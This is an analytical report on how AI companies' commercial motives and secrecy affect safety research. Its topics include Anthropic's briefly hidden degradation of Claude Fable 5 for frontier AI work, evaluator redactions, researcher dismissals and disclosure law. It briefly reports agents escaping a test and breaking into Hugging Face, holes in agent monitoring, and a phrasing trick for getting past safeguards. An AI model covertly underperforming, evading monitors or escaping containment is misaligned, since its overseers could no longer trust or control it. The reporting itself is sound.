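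Companies can enforce these rules without going to court. OpenAI can suspend an account if its use could cause "risk or harm to OpenAI", and Anthropic reserves the right to suspend access without notice. Both accept appeals, but a successful appeal may come too late for a study that compares a model before and after an update. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could produce near-copies of film stills.

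### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with fewer safeguards to a few vetted partners. The launch announcement described new safeguards in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a request triggered one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and Anthropic would tell the user. Anthropic's developer guide *Classifier Fallback & Billing* listed the same areas.

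Under another safeguard, Fable 5 would give less effective help with frontier model development. Anthropic described this on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page safety document published with the model. Its examples were building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure for training across many computers, and designing machine-learning chips.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which says these limits "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well. Anthropic said it could do this by changing the user's prompt before it reached the model, adding a "steering vector" to the model's internal signals to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or fine-tuning a small number of weights.

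Anthropic gave a commercial reason and a safety reason for the technical limits. Its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and the limits would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". It also feared speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well safeguarded. Anthropic (2026) kept both reasons in the revised system card, along with an admission that it was unsure how severe the risks of faster AI development were.

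Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included both open-source researchers and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that the limits would also hinder people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

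Anthropic backed down on 10 June, apologising and saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The revised system card of 11 June says the Claude apps visibly switch affected requests to an Opus model. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request and gives a reason, and developers can choose to have another model answer. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) points out that these changes disclosed the restrictions to researchers but did not give them access.

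### The case for the limits and the case against

Anthropic gave a technical reason for the secrecy. When a safeguard is visible, attackers can see whether each attempt has worked and reword a request until it gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to catch a wider range of requests, including more that are harmless, and takes longer to build. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that invisible limits had let it release the model quickly with "very few false positives".

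In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi thought keeping the restrictions secret was a serious mistake but defended their aim. The post argued that Anthropic's main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom contracts and account bans are almost useless, and that anyone who disliked the restrictions could still use Opus 4.8. The visible version of the restrictions may achieve what Anthropic wanted. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable 5 to speed up their own model development.

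Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why AI research didn't get the same visible switch as biology and cybersecurity. He concluded that the measure for AI research looked far more like protection of Anthropic's competitive position. Anthropic's explanation, that a visible safeguard would have taken longer, partly answers this. Lambert replied in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that a company whose safeguards aren't ready should delay the release. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, which gave it a commercial reason not to wait, though no public evidence shows that this affected the decision.

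Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, slowing everyone except the leader addresses only part of it. Anthropic can reply that its safeguards are better, but the restriction applied to customers regardless of their safeguards, so a careful nonprofit faced the same limits as a careless rival.

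Critics can also cite the system card, in which Anthropic lists "undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers" among the ways a misaligned model could cause harm. For two days, Anthropic's policy was to make a model quietly less useful to those same developers. People chose and disclosed this policy, unlike sabotage by a misaligned model, but an affected customer would have had the same trouble detecting its effects.

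The card also says that Mythos 5 was far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers, and that Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress from AI. This suggests that the benefit of withholding this help was modest at the time. The safety concern could still be sincere, since a model can be a useful assistant long before it can replace a research team.

The safeguard's design fits either motive. A company concerned only with safety would want to exempt trustworthy developers. If it cared only about sales, it would probably want to restrict more than pretraining, training infrastructure and chips. The autumn list of restricted tasks included low-level programming for "certain non-standard chips". If these are Chinese chips, the safeguard also supports the export controls Anthropic favours.

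### What 0.03% of traffic means

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The figure says little about the effect on an AI researcher, because most traffic has nothing to do with building models. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have reached more than 30% of their requests:

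0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

Organisations that build models probably use Claude much more than average. At ten times the average, the share would be about 3%. Either way, the effect on them would have been far greater than the headline figure.

Secrecy also harmed people whose requests never triggered the safeguard. Researchers who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model was weak, the question was badly worded or Anthropic had interfered. The blogger who defended the safeguard's aim thought this suspicion did more damage than a visible safeguard that triggered ten times as often.

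Hidden limits on a model could distort a safety evaluation. In an invented example, an evaluator gives the model 200 research tasks, 30 of them in the restricted area. Without the limits, the model could solve 60% of every kind of task, but with them it solves only 20% of the 30 restricted tasks.

| | Tasks scored | Tasks solved | Measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 200 | 120 | 60% |
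| Hidden limits | 200 | 108 | 54% |
| Visible switch | 170 | 102 | 60%, with 30 tasks untested |

Hidden limits cause an evaluator to report the wrong number without knowing it. The visible switch prevents this by showing which tasks to leave out, but the evaluator still can't measure the model's ability to do them. Those tasks matter a great deal for safety because they help show how far AI can speed up its own development. METR, an outside evaluator, tested Mythos 5 on automated research before its release, but an academic who wanted to check the result would have only the restricted version.

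### Where the limits stood in the autumn

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the restriction as covering "a narrow set" of frontier development tasks. The software checks everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so a document can trigger a safeguard even when the user's question is harmless. At launch, users couldn't ask Fable 5 about its own system card. A commenter on Lambert's second post said the safeguards had flagged a question about why nobody had followed up a niche 2012 machine-learning paper.

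Anthropic later extended similar limits to a cheaper model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some requests to Opus 5.5 now go to Opus 5. Anthropic says the limits shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research. It also charges for requests that its frontier-development, distillation and biology safeguards block before the model answers. It says that charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks, and that these three categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September. A researcher who wanted to check those rates would have to pay for the blocked requests.

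Vetted users can get some other safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the September release, which offered this for the life sciences, with cybersecurity to follow. Neither help page mentions a similar programme for research on model development, although Lambert asked in June for one covering academics and nonprofits.

Treating biologists and AI researchers differently may look commercial, since a hospital studying viruses doesn't compete with Anthropic, but there is also a safety explanation. A vetted biologist can use the model for medicine without working on weapons. If the feared harm is faster AI development, even a well-meaning researcher may contribute to it by publishing a better training method. That argument is much weaker for a study that only measures what the model can do.

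Data storage can be another obstacle. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic stores Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a violation. Keeping this data helps Anthropic investigate misuse, but a researcher may have promised participants that no outside company would keep their confidential interviews.

### Safety research near the boundary

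Much safety research uses the same techniques as commercial development.

| Study | Why it is useful for safety | Rule it may run into |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous biology out of training data | May keep a model from learning how to make weapons | Limits on help with pretraining |
| Training a small model on a large model's answers | Tests whether safeguards carry over | Ban on competing models; distillation checks |
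| Designing chips that report how people use them | Could help governments verify an agreement on AI | Limits on help with chip design |
| Testing jailbreaks | Finds weaknesses before criminals do | Ban on bypassing protective measures |
| Asking a model to repeat its full reasoning | May show whether its summary leaves anything out | Distillation checks |
| Measuring whether a model can do AI research | Gives warning of faster AI development | Limits on the tasks in the test |

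A jailbreak test can breach the terms even if the model answers every question. A study of data filtering may be lawful and within the terms, but the researcher loses Fable 5's help with some of the programming. Opus 4.8 is a capable substitute, so the study might only take longer. A substitute wouldn't work for the last study in the table because the researcher wants to measure Fable 5 itself.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is usually further from the boundary of permitted use because researchers often work on models that already exist. Even so, thezvi quotes a user who said Fable 5 would help with interpretability as long as requests repeated "for safety reasons" and never used the word "improve". The blogger presumed this was mostly a joke, but it illustrates a weakness of visible safeguards, because a distiller could learn to use the same words.

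Researchers can get around these restrictions, and around hidden reasoning traces, by studying open-weight models, but the results can't show whether Anthropic's best model has a particular flaw.

### Proving that a researcher is genuine

In February 2026, Anthropic announced stricter checks on educational and security-research accounts in response to distillation. One reseller's network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic didn't say what the new checks involved or how many genuine researchers they turned away.

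Researchers and distillers are hard to tell apart by their requests. Anthropic lists large volume, repetitive prompts and a focus on a narrow set of skills as signs of distillation, but a good benchmark often has all three. A researcher who asks 5,000 questions 20 times each, to measure how much the answers vary, sends 100,000 requests, about two-thirds as many as DeepSeek sent in its distillation campaign.

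Prompts sent to train a competing model can also resemble researchers' prompts. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which safety researchers also do when they have too many answers to read. DeepSeek also asked Claude for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics. Someone studying political censorship might send many of the same questions.

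Identity checks can help researchers, because a company that knows an account belongs to a university team has less reason to treat 100,000 requests as an attack. But they can hinder researchers at small institutions, who may have no recognised employer to vouch for them, and they require anonymous critics to identify themselves to the company they are studying.

Verification also lets a company recognise an evaluator's account. The company could then give that account better service than ordinary customers get, either deliberately or because it has exempted the account from certain safeguards. Researchers could check for this by running a small sample of the same questions through an ordinary account, but that may break the rules on automated access or multiple accounts.

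### The 2024 request for a copyright exemption

Researchers have also sought protection under copyright law. In the 2024 round of exemptions from section 1201, the American anti-circumvention law, Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office to let researchers bypass technical protections on generative AI models to study bias and share their methods. Supporters, including academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes security research, wanted to protect research into other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported protecting good-faith research of this kind.

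The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice that October. The Office accepted that the research was important but thought the main obstacles, such as account bans and limits on use, came from companies' control over their own services and not from section 1201. An exemption wouldn't have stopped a company from closing an account. The Office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

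This reasoning fits the evidence from contracts. A researcher who types an unusual prompt into a chatbot may not be breaking a copyright lock, but can still breach the terms of service. The ruling didn't affect that breach or the company's response to it, and it didn't declare the research unlawful.

The exemptions granted in 2024 last until October 2027, and the current round will determine what replaces them. A new request would be stronger if it concerned locks on models that people download. A researcher who removed such a lock to test a model's worst-case abilities would break a technical protection on a machine they controlled, much as Halderman and Felten did with music CDs. Even then, section 1201 would apply only if the lock protected a copyrighted work. The model's software might qualify as one even if its weights didn't.

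### Promises not to sue or ban

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account bans. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed rules for reporting flaws responsibly, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension while they did the research. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support.

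Researchers need both promises because a legal safe harbour addresses the fear of a lawsuit over what they publish, but they can still lose the account the study depends on. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, or that companies at least offer a transparent appeal.

When Longpre and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had programmes that paid for reports of security flaws or offered some legal protection, but Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to sue over good-faith testing of its AI systems and to grant a limited waiver of conflicting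 terms.

These proposals were written mainly for people who test a model and report what they find, so they fit jailbreak research well. They are much less clear about a researcher who trains a new model on the company's model's answers, because the new model could compete with the company's, whatever the researcher intended. A company could reasonably worry that a distiller would claim the same protection, especially since distillers have already posed as researchers.

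A safe harbour could deal with this by setting conditions on the new model. For example, a university team might be allowed to train a small student model to test whether it keeps the teacher's refusals, if the team didn't sell the student, kept its weights private and deleted them after an agreed period for checking the results. These conditions would protect the company's sales and keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but they would stop other researchers from examining the student later.

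Anthropic's commercial terms already allow exceptions with its express approval, so the company could permit such studies without rewriting its ban on competing models. The decision would be more credible if it came from someone who wasn't also responsible for sales. Researchers would also need to know in advance which projects qualify, since few can plan a year's work around an approval they might not get.

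Even if researchers were protected from lawsuits and bans, a restricted model would still refuse some of their requests. Some of the studies near the boundary would therefore need an account on which the company had turned off the relevant safeguard, as Anthropic does for some life scientists. A company could limit the account to a fixed set of tests and monitor it closely, which would give away much less than unrestricted use.

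## Secrecy, publication and outside evaluators

Researchers employed or invited in by an AI company can study things that ordinary customers can't see, but the company has a say in how much of their results others can read. It can cite confidentiality as the reason for holding back a paper, removing parts of an evaluator's report or dismissing an employee for sharing too much.

### Papers held back at Google DeepMind

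In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that reflected badly on its Gemini models.

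Only the first of those reasons has much to do with protecting know-how. A new training method is valuable because rivals lack it. One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than competitors. A finding that Gemini is less safe gives a rival's engineers nothing to copy, though it might help the rival's sales. The same employee said DeepMind also blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publication might have looked hostile.

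DeepMind answered that it had always been committed to advancing AI research, and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities, and said it routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. The same person said the changes would help researchers who were frustrated at working on papers that the company later refused to release. That may well be true, but researchers will also learn which topics to avoid, and outsiders will find it harder to detect studies that were never started than papers that were blocked.

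The claim about the Gemini paper comes from one anonymous employee, so it is weak evidence of a general practice. Google has also published unflattering safety results since then, including its October 2026 account of the training error that made a model hide its shortcuts. There is no public sign that DeepMind has dropped the stricter review.

Other companies reportedly became more cautious too. In autumn 2025 The Information reported that Meta had added a layer of review for papers from FAIR, a research lab known for publishing openly. That December, Wired reported complaints that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on AI's economic harms. OpenAI disputed the complaints. Neither case involved safety research, and the second concerned reputation more than trade secrets.

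Withholding safety methods makes it harder for other companies to adopt them. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Staff at one company read another's papers and risk reports to see how it trains or monitors its models, but usually find too little detail to copy the method. The public benefits when a rival copies a better way of catching a misbehaving model, but a company that treats every useful method as a trade secret sees this as a loss.

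Some safety methods also make a model easier to sell, which complicates the decision whether to publish them. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and became a standard way of making chatbots people would pay for.

### What evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators can tell the public things that a company's own staff can't, if their contracts allow it. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has worked under several kinds of agreement. It ran its first pilots, on GPT-4 and Claude, entirely under non-disclosure agreements. METR later said nobody should call these pilots audits, because it had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

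Later agreements let METR publish more. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR left some longer extracts from reasoning traces and details of an "assurance checklist" out of its report, but Sato said in an online comment that the redactions did not affect the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, and then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

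In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave METR staff much the same access as its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. OpenAI had long let outsiders test early versions of its models, as its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced terms for four "embedded" assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining models' behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

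| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can, using company equipment and internal tools | Whatever falls within the scope agreed with each organisation |
| What they can publish | Their own risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto | Their own findings, independently |
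| What the company can remove | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask an assessor to delay publication. A delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes in a related item that OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production systems. Publishing the details before then would have helped anyone trying to evade the monitoring. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is merely embarrassing. An assessor can refuse, but may hesitate to annoy a company that controls its access.

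Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Accenture's main business includes helping companies use AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with an AI developer. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

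The right to veto a report can matter less than how much the evaluator sees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic removed nothing. The review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. When METR later used much deeper access to study how fast Anthropic was progressing, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. A company has more to redact when an evaluator sees more of its secrets, so the depth of access and the right to publish need to improve together.

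Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would be unable to silence its new evaluators. The company can't suppress their conclusions, but it can still withhold the evidence readers would need to judge those conclusions.

### The evidence missing from METR's report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

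Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

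A reader of the remaining public evidence could conclude that the pace of progress had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled. Progress on Anthropic's combined benchmark score had sped up 1.9-fold, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR used the private evidence to help choose between these readings, and the public has to trust its choice.

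The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the rate doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution, or 1.5 times if AI's share were 50%. The difference matters because progress caused by AI may speed up further as models improve, while hiring more people doesn't have that effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one employee told METR hiring was probably the largest factor. Readers can't see all the evidence that led METR to think otherwise.

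Secrecy also hid detail in Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

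METR could make that comparison only because it had seen both versions. It doesn't always judge whether Anthropic was right to leave something out. METR read five passages missing from the public version of the February 2026 report for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but did not assess whether Anthropic should have disclosed other private evidence.

Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have addressed how much of its resources a company really devotes to safety, which outsiders can hardly study. The reason for the cancellation isn't public.

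Anthropic says its redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers. As with the limits on Fable 5, the redactions could reflect a concern for safety or a wish to protect its lead. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, gave both reasons in a letter to a committee of British MPs. White called the redacted information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

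The two reasons apply more strongly to some kinds of evidence than to others. A description of how Anthropic removed a bottleneck would help a competitor's engineers more than a single figure for its overall algorithmic progress, which would mostly show how fast Anthropic is moving. Even that figure could encourage a rival to spend more.

The MPs asked for the full report on 27 November, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping material from the public, but that it did not rule out showing the material to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. British committees can demand documents but have little power to punish a refusal, especially by a company based abroad.

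Every extra reader creates some risk of a leak. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive but regards both incidents as near misses. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes restricting each project to the people working on it and referring to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". Precautions like these reduce the risk of showing an evaluator a secret, but they don't help with publication, because rivals can read a public report.

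METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although companies supply it with access and tokens. It acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Any evaluator that needs a company's permission to return would face the same problem.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. News emerged in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an investigation into how they had handled sensitive information.

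In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, without giving further details. He said talking to METR was his job.

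Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. The three researchers wrote in an open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests as a company.

OpenAI disputes this. It says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and breached trust, and that their dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. It has not said publicly what they shared or which rules they broke.

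Outsiders therefore can't tell which account is closer to the truth. Both could be partly true, because an employee might break a real confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator a fuller picture. The important question is then whether the rule protected dangerous information, such as a way to attack OpenAI's systems, or information that would only have helped a competitor. A company can have good reason to discipline the employee in either case, but the public loses more when the company strictly enforces the second kind of rule.

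Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The researchers have an interest in saying so, but such fear is plausible whatever they did. Colleagues know that three people lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, and that one of them blames contact with an evaluator. If they don't know what was allowed, their safest course is to say as little as possible.

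OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor the following month, so it had not cut METR off. For embedded assessment to work well, staff need a written rule on what they may show an assessor without asking anyone first.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to address it. US trade secret law protects people who report a suspected breach of the law in confidence to an official or a lawyer. Neither provision covers an employee who gives the same information to a private evaluator such as METR.

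### Models for trusted partners only

A company can also withhold a model entirely or release it only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A limited release makes misuse harder because the company knows who its customers are, and it gives the partners time to fix their own software.

The same limits are a strong defence against copying. Anthropic accused distillers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, which nobody could hide among a few dozen known partners. A partner could still pass on the model's answers, but the company would have far fewer suspects.

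Independent researchers usually lose access too, but the risk of copying is a weak reason to exclude them. If a company has 40 business partners, each equally likely to leak the model's answers, admitting four research groups that are no more likely to leak would raise the expected number of leaks by at most a tenth. The company could reduce the added risk by limiting how many questions the researchers ask. It might still exclude them because they could publish criticism, a reason unrelated to safety.

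A company's choice of partners for early access gives some clue to its motive. If the aim is to repair flaws before attackers find them, the partners need to include volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software, even though they can pay little. A list of only large customers would suit a company that mainly wanted revenue and protection from copying. An end date would also help indicate the motive, because the safety case for limiting access weakens once other models with the same abilities are widely available.

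When a company keeps a model entirely internal, outsiders may not even know it exists. METR found it useful to learn when each Anthropic model had become available to most employees, since an unreleased model can already help build the next one. But METR relied on records and interviews for that study and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

Government testers may not fill the gap if companies can decline to take part. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September.

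### Trade-secret exceptions in California and the EU

SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them.

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the redacted text for five years.

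The developer makes the initial decision about what to redact, and no official has to approve it. An unjustified redaction carries some risk, because the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect that a redaction was unjustified, and the developer has removed the text that might provide one.

Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies disclose more to the regulator than to the public. The code is voluntary, but following it helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office their full safety reports, leaving out only what national security law requires them to withhold. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The companies also publish summaries when this is needed to deal with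 a serious risk, but they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

European officials can therefore compare the full report with the public summary, which California's law doesn't routinely allow. The code also asks companies to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including any reasoning traces, even though this may reveal trade secrets. Readers of the public summary still can't tell whether an official has looked at a particular omission or agreed with it.

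### What helps attackers and what helps only rivals

Companies usually cite the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity together as reasons for secrecy, though the two call for different treatment. In its October announcement, Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors "or is commercially sensitive, like compute or training information".

| Information | Use to an attacker | Use to a rival | Treatment that would fit |
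|---|---|---|---|
| An unrepaired hole in a company's monitoring | High | Low | Publish after the repair, with a deadline |
| Detailed results from a test of weapons knowledge | High | Low | Show to governments and vetted evaluators; publish the conclusion |
| A method that speeds up AI research | Mostly indirect | High | Show to evaluators in confidence |
| A better way to detect deception by a model | Low, unless it reveals how to avoid detection | High, and the public gains if rivals adopt it | Publish |
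| The share of computing power spent on safety | Very low | Some | Publish a range |
| A model's poor score on a safety test | Usually low | Mainly useful in marketing | Publish |

The third row is the hardest to judge because a company can argue that publishing a faster route to more capable AI would endanger everyone, and nobody can test that argument without seeing the method. Confidential review by someone the company doesn't choose would at least distinguish a real safety concern from ordinary commercial caution.

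Neither SB 53 nor the EU code treats commercial secrets differently from dangerous information in its rules on what the public may read. SB 53 lists trade secrets and public safety as separate grounds for redaction, so a careful reader can sometimes tell which one a company has used, but either is enough. The EU code likewise lets companies remove both commercial information and dangerous details from their summaries. It comes closer to treating the two differently in its rules on what companies must show officials, because they can't withhold anything from the AI Office on the grounds that it is commercially sensitive.

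American chemicals law has made a similar distinction for decades. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, companies can keep their manufacturing processes secret but generally can't withhold health and safety studies as confidential. The Environmental Protection Agency has to check at least a quarter of most kinds of secrecy claim, and most claims lapse after ten years unless the company justifies them again. An AI law could copy the first two rules almost unchanged, but secrecy claims would need to lapse much sooner. METR estimates that in the year to October 2026 Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in about two years at its earlier pace, so a secret that deserved protection at the start of that year might have been worth little by the end.

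## What the published research record shows

If commercial motives steer safety research, the effect may be visible in the papers that companies and universities publish. Several groups have counted those papers by topic and found clear differences between companies and universities, but none set out to measure the wish to protect models from copying.

### Papers from five companies and six universities

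*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. Of these papers, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability, a broad category that included bias, privacy and performance testing.

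Authors from several institutions often share a paper, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which gives each institution credit in proportion to its authors:

credit = the institution's authors ÷ all the paper's authors

If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities produced 3,578. The method gives equal credit to the person who led the work and someone who helped for a week.

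Strauss and colleagues first looked for safety papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment", "bias" and "testing", which kept about half the papers. They then used a small OpenAI language model to screen the titles and abstracts of those papers. The model rejected about two-thirds of them and assigned each of the rest to one of eight categories.

Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as people intend) and on testing and evaluation, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

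Strauss and colleagues also searched for keywords linked to high-risk uses and problems. These keywords appeared in 4% of all company papers on generative AI and 6% of all university papers on it, including papers that weren't about safety. The table shows five of the eight areas they searched for.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
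|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Relative to their total output, the universities published about two and a half times as much as the companies on medicine and nearly three times as much on misinformation. The companies published twice as much as the universities on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors. We would expect this if companies favour problems that annoy paying customers. Without the accuracy papers, the overall shares would be roughly 3% for companies and 5% for universities.

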